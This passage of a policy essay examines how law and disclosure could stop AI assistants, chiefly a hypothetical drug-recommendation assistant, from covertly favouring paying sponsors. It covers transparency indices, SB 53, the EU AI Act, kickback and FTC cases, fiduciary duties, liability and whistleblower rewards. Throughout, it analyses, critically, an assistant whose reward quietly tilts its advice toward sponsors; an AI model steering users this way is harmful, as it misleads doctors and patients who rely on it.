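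Companies probably changed less than the fall in the average score suggests. The researchers made the questions more demanding in 2025 and added four companies that all scored below the average. Without those four, the average would have been about 49. But the new questions alone are unlikely to explain why Meta dropped from 60 to 31 and the French company Mistral from 55 to 18. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power, and the use and effects of their models.

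Buyers can use this index to compare general models, but it does not score OpenEvidence or Workday. One of its criteria has been whether a developer describes the objectives of each stage of training. A company can answer that it trained the model on people's ratings (q in the drug assistant's formula) without revealing whether income also counted (λ).

Companies' published research leaves a similar gap. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Ilan Strauss and colleagues, 2025) compared five leading AI companies with six American universities, using 1,178 papers on AI safety and reliability published between January 2020 and March 2025. The companies increasingly concentrated on making models behave as intended and testing them before release, and paid less attention to problems in products already in use. There were large gaps in research on healthcare, finance, and persuasive or addictive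 features.

Companies may well study these subjects without publishing the results. A company that sells advertising almost certainly measures how its product influences people. Keeping such results private makes the gap worse for outsiders, who cannot get the usage data to do the research themselves.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires some disclosure. When a developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish basic facts such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions. Developers with yearly revenue above $500 million must also publish their plan for managing catastrophic risks and a summary of their risk assessments. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

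The law also bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation for large developers. But it defines a catastrophe as a single incident, involving dangers such as weapons or loss of control, that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. These provisions would not cover a false statement about advertising in a chatbot's answers. Companies can also redact trade secrets from what they publish.

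The European Union's AI Act comes closer to covering commercial aims. Since August 2025, companies releasing new general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training content, including the main websites they collected text from. They must also keep technical documents covering their important design choices and "what the model is designed to optimise for". To describe its model honestly, the invented company would have to mention λ. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine a company that gives it misleading information up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is more.

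However, the company gives those documents to regulators on request and not to the public, so a doctor or a competitor cannot check the answer. The duty to document also does not cover most specialised systems. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that fine-tunes someone else's model generally has to document the result as a new model only if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. A typical fine-tuning run uses far less, and a system prompt or a search-ranking bonus needs no training.

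The Act has a similar documentation duty for high-risk systems, which include tools for screening job applicants. The duty was due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying it, possibly until December 2027. Like the audit laws, these rules don't require a company that makes a drug or shopping assistant to tell the public whether revenue influenced the assistant's training.

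### When disclosure makes advice worse

A company that admits its conflict of interest may not help its users by doing so. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested this in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). Students guessed the value of coins in a jar they saw briefly and from a distance. Advisers, who could examine the jar closely, each sent a student a suggestion. Some advisers earned more if the student guessed accurately, and others if the student guessed high.

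| Adviser's pay | Average suggestion | Student's average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards accuracy | $16.48 | $14.21 |
| Rewards high guesses, student not told | $20.16 | $16.81 |
| Rewards high guesses, student told | $24.16 | $18.14 |

Disclosure made the students more sceptical. They guessed $6.02 below the suggestion when they knew about the conflict and $3.35 below it when they did not. But the advisers had raised their suggestions by $4, which was more than the extra $2.67 the students subtracted. As a result, students earned less with disclosure and advisers earned more.

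Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers may exaggerate more because they expect listeners to discount what they say, or because they feel free to mislead people who have had fair warning. The second reason could apply to the managers who set a language model's reward signal, though not to the model itself, which has no conscience. A label saying "supported by advertising" might make a small λ seem fair to those managers. Users may also not discount the model's advice enough. In the book experiment, a warning and "Sponsored" labels reduced sponsored choices only slightly.

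The advisers in this experiment were anonymous and could not lose customers, and later research suggests that both facts matter. Bryan Church and Xi Kuang (2009) found that disclosure reduced bias when the person receiving the advice could pay to punish the adviser. Sunita Sah and George Loewenstein (2014) let advisers choose whether to accept a conflict of interest, and found that more of them declined when they would have to disclose it.

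Who makes the disclosure can also matter. Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013) found that people sometimes follow an adviser they distrust because refusing would look like an accusation. The pressure was weaker when the disclosure came from someone other than the adviser or when people could decide in private. A doctor typing questions into an assistant is already alone, so this pressure is probably weaker with AI.

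The coin experiment is therefore a good argument against relying on a vague label, but not against publishing facts that could damage the company. Suppose a drug assistant's maker had to publish every quarter what each sponsor paid and how often the assistant recommended that sponsor's drugs over equally good alternatives. Few doctors would read the table, but hospitals, competing manufacturers and journalists would, and the company might decide that some sponsors' money was not worth the trouble.

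## What can law add to promises, tests and reports?

A company required to publish its sponsors' payments could still accept them. Lawmakers can ban the payments, require the company to put its users first, punish it for misleading people, or make it pay for the harm it causes. The choice matters because a ban on selling places in a drug assistant's search ranking, for example, would not prevent a reward signal from favouring sponsors by accident.

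### Forbidding the conflict

The federal anti-kickback statute already outlaws some conflicts of interest in American health care. Under the statute, it is a crime to knowingly and wilfully pay or accept anything of value for referring patients or recommending a product, if a federal programme such as Medicare might pay the bill. The maximum penalty is ten years in prison and a $100,000 fine, according to the Social Security Administration's *Criminal Penalties for Acts Involving Federal Health Care Programs*. A payment can break the law even if only one of its purposes is to obtain referrals.

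The statute covers recommendations made by software, as the Practice Fusion case showed. If a manufacturer paid the company behind the drug assistant to rank its drug higher, it would be buying recommendations, and both companies could be prosecuted.

A software company can risk breaking the law without changing any recommendation. Baird and Bachenheimer (2026), in *OIG Advisory Opinion*, reproduce much of a June 2026 opinion from the health department's Office of Inspector General (OIG). It concerned software that hospitals use to find home-care agencies for patients who are about to leave. As the agency requesting the opinion understood it, hospitals could see every agency in the region, but only agencies that paid for the software could receive and accept requests electronically. Hospitals often gave the patient to whichever agency answered first, so agencies that didn't pay had little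 chance. OIG concluded that agencies would get patients because they had paid rather than because they gave good care, and that the fees could be illegal if the parties had the necessary intent.

OIG has been more tolerant of ordinary advertising. Bass, Berry & Sims' *OIG Approves Online Platform’s Per-Booking Fees* describes an OIG opinion on a website where patients book medical appointments. Doctors paid the website for each new patient and for sponsored placements. OIG treated both as payments for recommendations but decided not to penalise them, partly because the fees matched market value and paying more did not move a doctor up the ordinary search results. The law firm infers that clearly labelled adverts may be acceptable, but that paid placements may not be if they are mixed in with ordinary results and look the same.

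The drug assistant's adverts would be riskier than the website's, even if they were labelled. OIG also counted in the website's favour that it did not promote particular treatments and was not in a doctor's position of trust. An advert for a named drug, shown next to advice about a patient, is harder to defend on either ground.

OIG's approval also depended on the company's own description of its algorithm. OIG had already learned that some of the website's practices might differ from those the company had described for an earlier opinion.

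In April 2025 a federal appeals court overturned the conviction of Mark Sorensen, whose company supplied orthopaedic braces. Marketing firms advertised the braces, and sales agents faxed prefilled prescriptions to the doctors of interested patients. The court held that Sorensen had paid for advertising, not referrals, partly because doctors used their own judgement and declined 80% of the orders (Venable, *Defense-Friendly Anti-Kickback Statute and False Claims Act Marketing and Advertising Decisions*, 2025). Other appeals courts have treated payments to advertisers differently, according to McDonald Hopkins' *Seventh Circuit clarifies Anti-Kickback Statute*.

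The company behind the drug assistant could cite Sorensen's case, since a doctor still signs every prescription. But doctors ignored most of Sorensen's faxes, whereas they consult a drug assistant because they trust its advice. A sponsor that bought a hidden bonus would be paying to influence doctors through that trust.

The statute has two large gaps. It protects spending by federal health programmes, so it does nothing for shoppers or job applicants. It also requires knowing and wilful conduct, so it would not cover the company that rewarded longer reading times without noticing that this favoured sponsors.

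Current proposals to ban advertising in chatbots mostly concern children. The Youth AI Privacy Act would ban chatbots from showing adverts to minors and let the Federal Trade Commission, state attorneys general and private plaintiffs enforce the ban. The Senate Commerce Committee approved it unanimously in August 2026, according to the Office of Senator Markey's *Senator Markey Celebrates Unanimous Committee Passage of His Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026). A rival bill, the SAFE KIDS Act, would also ban adverts to child users and require annual independent child-safety audits, according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026).

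California has acted on a related problem. In September, its governor signed bills that, among other things, limit chatbot sessions to protect children (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). Such limits weaken a company's incentive to keep children talking, whether it earns money from adverts or subscriptions.

These bills sensibly start with children, who are especially poor at recognising a sales pitch, but they would not help a doctor using the drug assistant. Populer's *AI-Powered CDS in Medicine* reports that, for doctors, Nina Singh and Michelle Mello proposed labelling adverts, separating them from clinical answers and strictly limiting how far advertisers can target particular questions. The limit on targeting would be the easiest to check, since a tester could ask about diabetes and see whether diabetes adverts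 appeared.

### A duty of loyalty

Instead of listing forbidden payments, a law could require the company to act in its users' interests. Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, made an influential proposal of this kind in *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016). People give online companies sensitive information and cannot see how the companies use it, much as patients confide in doctors. Balkin argued that the companies should therefore have a duty not to use the information against those people. He did not think this would rule out advertising.

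Lina Khan, who later chaired the FTC, and David Pozen replied in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). They pointed out that directors already owe duties to shareholders. If a company earns its money by holding users' attention and selling it to advertisers, its directors would have to be loyal to both shareholders and users, whose interests conflict. They also feared that a reassuring label would distract lawmakers from stronger measures, such as restricting the business model.

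Directors have no duty to make money illegally, so a statute could give users' interests priority. The practical part of the objection is harder to answer. A lawyer may have a conflict of interest with one client and can decline that case, but a company that earns its money from advertising has the conflict in every conversation. A court would have to supervise its whole business.

Lange responds by narrowing the duty to assistants that people use over long periods. A developer takes on the duty by designing a product that presents itself as acting for the user and invites reliance, even if the terms of service deny it. Erickson also bases the duty on products designed to seem like personal advisers, and answers the objection that a chatbot is only a tool by suggesting that the duty could fall on the company. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) describes a version that would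 instead require the AI system itself to act strictly in its user's interests while avoiding wrongdoing. That is a useful aim for training, but a court needs a company to hold responsible, because the company can change the model's instructions at any time.

Under Lange's version, the drug assistant's developer would have to set λ, the weight of advertising income in the reward, to zero. It would also have to separate the staff responsible for engagement figures from those who design the training, and have independent reviewers check the training against doctors' interests. The developer would record why it made each change. If engineers proposed rewarding reading time, the record would show whether anyone had asked how this affected sponsored drugs.

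Since a company can breach Lange's duty without harming anyone, a court would look mainly at who set the reward, what their targets were and what they knew. Courts applying trust law generally resolve doubts against a trustee who kept poor records. They can also make a disloyal trustee hand over the profit even if the beneficiary lost nothing. Applied to AI, these rules would give companies a reason to keep honest records and remove the gain from steering. Lange's proposals concern how companies should organise themselves rather than individual lawsuits, so legislators would still have to decide who could sue.

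They would also have to decide who deserves the loyalty. Under Lange's duty, developers owe it to users but not to other people the system affects. Such a duty could make a hiring tool or an insurer's forecast serve the organisation using it more faithfully without making it any better for the applicant or patient.

### Punishing deception

Consumer protection law allows a company to have a conflict of interest but not to mislead people about it. The FTC Act prohibits deceptive practices. Under the FTC's long-standing test, a statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choice. The FTC does not have to prove that anyone meant to deceive.

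The drug assistant's case is much like one the FTC brought in 2020 against LendEDU, a website that compared student loans and other financial products. LendEDU told readers that its rankings were objective and that payment did not affect them, but the FTC alleged that it had sold higher positions to lenders. LendEDU agreed to pay $350,000 and to stop misrepresenting its rankings.

If the drug assistant's company promised that advertisers never influence the assistant's answers, then rewarded the assistant for favouring sponsors, the FTC could make the same argument. It could also make that argument if the bias came from the reading-time reward, because the promise would be false whatever the engineers intended. The anti-kickback statute is much stricter about payments but does not cover this second case.

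According to Chambers and Partners' *Pharmaceutical Advertising 2026* (2026), the Food and Drug Administration has the main responsibility for prescription-drug adverts, state consumer laws also apply, and competitors that have lost business because of misleading advertising can sue under the Lanham Act. A generic drug maker would lose much more than any single patient, so it could afford to sue over a false claim of independence if it could find the evidence.

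A company can avoid much of this risk by promising less. If it describes its drug assistant as "supported by our partners", it has said little that anyone could prove false. Federal penalties are also weak. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for its first deceptive practice, and in 2021 the Supreme Court took away the agency's usual way of recovering customers' money through the courts.

In July 2023 the SEC proposed requiring brokers and investment advisers to do more than disclose conflicts of interest. Firms would have had to check any technology that predicts or guides investors' behaviour for conflicts that put the firm's interests ahead of the investor's, and eliminate or neutralise them. Gary Gensler, then the SEC's chair, argued that such technology could steer many investors at once. The SEC also reasoned that investors would struggle to understand disclosures about conflicts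 in complex, fast-changing software.

Two of the SEC's five commissioners voted against the proposal. They and the industry objected that its definition of technology was broad enough to include some spreadsheets, that existing duties already protected investors, and that firms would give up useful tools rather than examine every one. In June 2025, under new leadership, the SEC withdrew the proposal along with thirteen others.

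The objection about spreadsheets was a good reason to narrow the proposal, but the claim that existing duties were enough is less convincing. Schwab's automated adviser already owed its clients a fiduciary duty, but an adviser can usually meet that duty by disclosing a conflict and getting the client's informed consent. If Schwab had plainly told clients what holding the cash would cost them, it might have been able to continue the practice. The 2023 proposal would also have required Schwab to stop its bank's profits from influencing how much cash clients held. A medical version of the rule would make the drug assistant's company look for the reading-time bias instead of waiting for complaints.

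### Making the company pay

Liability gives a company a reason to take care when the harm is serious and a court can trace it to the product. If a driverless car injures someone, the victim has large medical bills and the crash is recorded. A company that expects to pay $10 million a year for such injuries will spend $3 million to halve them.

Suppose instead that the drug assistant has the one-point tilt described earlier, so it recommends the sponsor's drug in 51% of close cases, compared with 50% for an honest assistant. Of every 51 patients whose doctors received that recommendation, 50 would have got it anyway. In an ordinary civil case, a patient has to prove that the bias more likely than not caused the loss, but the chance that it did is only about 2%. Even a ten-point tilt raises that chance only to one in six, so every patient could lose even if the company were plainly biased.

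Few patients would sue. A patient who paid an extra $40 for the sponsor's drug would have to pay about ten times that to file a federal lawsuit. Lawyers can combine many small claims in a class action, but they would still struggle to show which patients the bias had affected.

Legislators can solve this by setting a fixed sum for each violation, which victims can claim without proving a loss. Oregon's SB 1546, a chatbot bill, includes such damages, and a new law in Washington also lets individuals sue, according to IAPP's *As chatbots go mainstream, new laws proliferate*. Experience with wiretapping laws suggests that fixed damages bring cases to court. Federal wiretap law lets courts award a victim $10,000 or more without proof of loss. Baker Botts' *AI Chatbot Regulation* (2026) counts two wiretap lawsuits over chatbots in 2021 and 30 in 2025. But those cases concern what chatbots record.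 Fixed damages can also ruin a company over a technical mistake that hurt nobody.

Insurance can turn occasional large claims into a regular cost that depends on how careful a company is. Tomei and colleagues describe commercial property owners who put on new roofs to get better terms from insurers. AI risks are harder to price, because insurers cannot easily inspect a model, courts have not settled who is liable, and a fault in one widely used base model could cause claims across many industries at once. Brundage and colleagues report that some insurers have begun to exclude harm caused by AI while others sell special policies for it. They want governments to decide promptly whether to allow the exclusions.

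None of this helps much with hidden steering. Insurers learn about risk from claims, and nobody files a claim over a bias they haven't noticed. A company whose drug assistant quietly favoured sponsors would therefore pay the same premium as a company whose assistant didn't.

### Employees who report wrongdoing

An engineer who saw the order to add a sponsor bonus can give evidence of why the company did it, which patients and testers lack. American law offers some employees a large reward for coming forward. Under the False Claims Act, a private person can sue on the government's behalf over false bills to federal programmes, and a claim that results from an illegal kickback counts as false. The company can owe three times the government's loss plus penalties, and the person who sued usually receives between 15% and 30% of what the government recovers. If the government lost $10 million and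 recovered three times that amount, the person's share would usually be $4.5 million to $9 million, before penalties. The Act also entitles an employee to reinstatement and double back pay if the company retaliates.

Such rewards could considerably change the calculation about reputation. Suppose ten employees know about the sponsor bonus and each has a 5% chance of reporting it in a given year. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. With d = 0.9 and a business that would not survive exposure, steering would then pay only if it brought in more than 3.6 times the company's honest profit, compared with 9% of that profit when the chance of detection was 1%.

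Outsiders have a harder time with these lawsuits. A doctor who used the booking website Zocdoc sued the company over its fees and alleged that it had obtained two favourable OIG opinions by withholding information. The government declined to join the case. According to Venable, an appeals court upheld the dismissal in April 2025 because Zocdoc had relied on those opinions. Someone with access to the company's internal emails might have been able to show what it told OIG and what it left out.

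Even a strong case can take years. A lawsuit filed in 2021 accused the online insurance broker eHealth of taking kickbacks to enrol people in particular Medicare Advantage plans, and the government joined it only in May 2025. Several appeals courts also require proof that the kickback caused the specific claim for payment. When an assistant is only slightly biased, that is as hard to prove as causation in a patient's own lawsuit.

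Legal protection for employees who report wrongdoing depends heavily on the industry. An employee of an automated investment adviser can report to the SEC and receive 10% to 30% of the penalties if they exceed $1 million. California's SB 53 protects certain staff of frontier AI developers, but mainly when they report catastrophic risks. A general state law may protect an engineer who reports a hidden commission in a shopping assistant, but the engineer has no comparable reward. Companies can also discourage employees from speaking out. Under OpenAI's exit agreements, departing staff could lose shares they had already earned if they criticised the company. OpenAI dropped these terms in May 2024, after journalists revealed them.

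Extending the rewards to cover any specialised system that conceals payments would be fairly cheap, since the government pays only when it recovers money. But it would not expose a bias that nobody inside the company had noticed.

### Costs, delays and captured regulators

Rules can hurt small companies more than large ones. If keeping records and hiring lawyers costs $500,000 a year, that is under 0.2% of OpenEvidence's estimated revenue but a quarter of the revenue of a start-up earning $2 million. Different rules in every state add to the cost. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states. Ambrose (2026) warns in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* that differing state laws would complicate compliance without protecting children well. Ambrose's think tank gets some of its money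 from technology companies, but complying with many different laws is a real problem for a firm with three employees and customers in every state.

The cost of compliance is a better argument against elaborate procedures than against simple prohibitions, because an honest start-up spends almost nothing to comply with a ban on selling hidden placement. Lawmakers could apply the ban to every company and require audits and detailed records only from those with more than a certain number of users.

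Delay can harm patients too. OIG's objection to the home-care software may discourage a tool that gets people out of hospital faster. The vendor could reduce the legal risk, though, by charging every agency the same fee, based only on its costs. Singh and Mello acknowledge that advertising gives doctors access to an assistant when their employers do not pay for a subscription. A total ban on advertising might leave a rural clinic without one.

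The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Large AI companies could do the same, especially if regulators' technical staff hope to work for them later. One defence is to let several parties enforce the same law. A company may win over one agency, but it is much harder to win over fifty state attorneys general, its competitors and its own engineers. The drawback is that the law is applied less consistently, as the disagreement among courts about paid advertising shows.

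### Publicly funded systems

A government could instead pay for an assistant that has no sponsors. In *Trustworthy AI Means Public AI* (2023), on the blog Schneier on Security, the security expert Bruce Schneier argues that commercial assistants will be "double agents" that appear to work for the user but secretly work for their owners. He notes that Google's founders warned in 1998 that advertising gives a search engine mixed incentives, but Google later sold adverts. He concludes that society needs open-source public models that large technology companies do not control.

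Schneier on Security's *Trust Issues in AI* mentions two existing public models, BLOOM, which a research collaboration built on public computers, and SEA-LION, the Singapore government's model for South-East Asian languages. But these are general models, and a company could still bias an assistant built on one. To prevent that in an assistant for doctors, a government would have to fund the finished product, including its search ranking and system prompt. That looks affordable. OpenEvidence, which makes an AI assistant for doctors, has an estimated revenue of $300 million a year, less than 0.1% of what Americans spend on prescription drugs.

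A public drug assistant would have a different conflict of interest, because governments buy drugs. An official who needs to cut spending could have the assistant favour the cheapest treatment, even for patients who would do better on a more expensive one. In Australia, a government seeking savings harmed welfare recipients with an automated system known as Robodebt. From 2015 the system compared recipients' reported income with an average of their yearly earnings, and demanded repayment when the two did not match. The method was unlawful, and it produced false debts for hundreds of thousands of people before the government abandoned it in 2019. The scheme was expected to save a lot of money, and officials kept it going despite legal warnings.

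Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *How to build AI for democracy*, accept that public bodies can become corrupt but point out that voters have some control over them. But elections are a blunt way to correct a drug ranking, since few people will change their vote over it. A public assistant would need the same outside tests and whistleblower protection as a private one, though it would have less excuse for secrecy because it has no competitors to hide its ranking code from. The government could publish the code and any rule for weighing a drug's cost against its benefit, so doctors could see when the assistant had preferred a treatment because it was cheaper.
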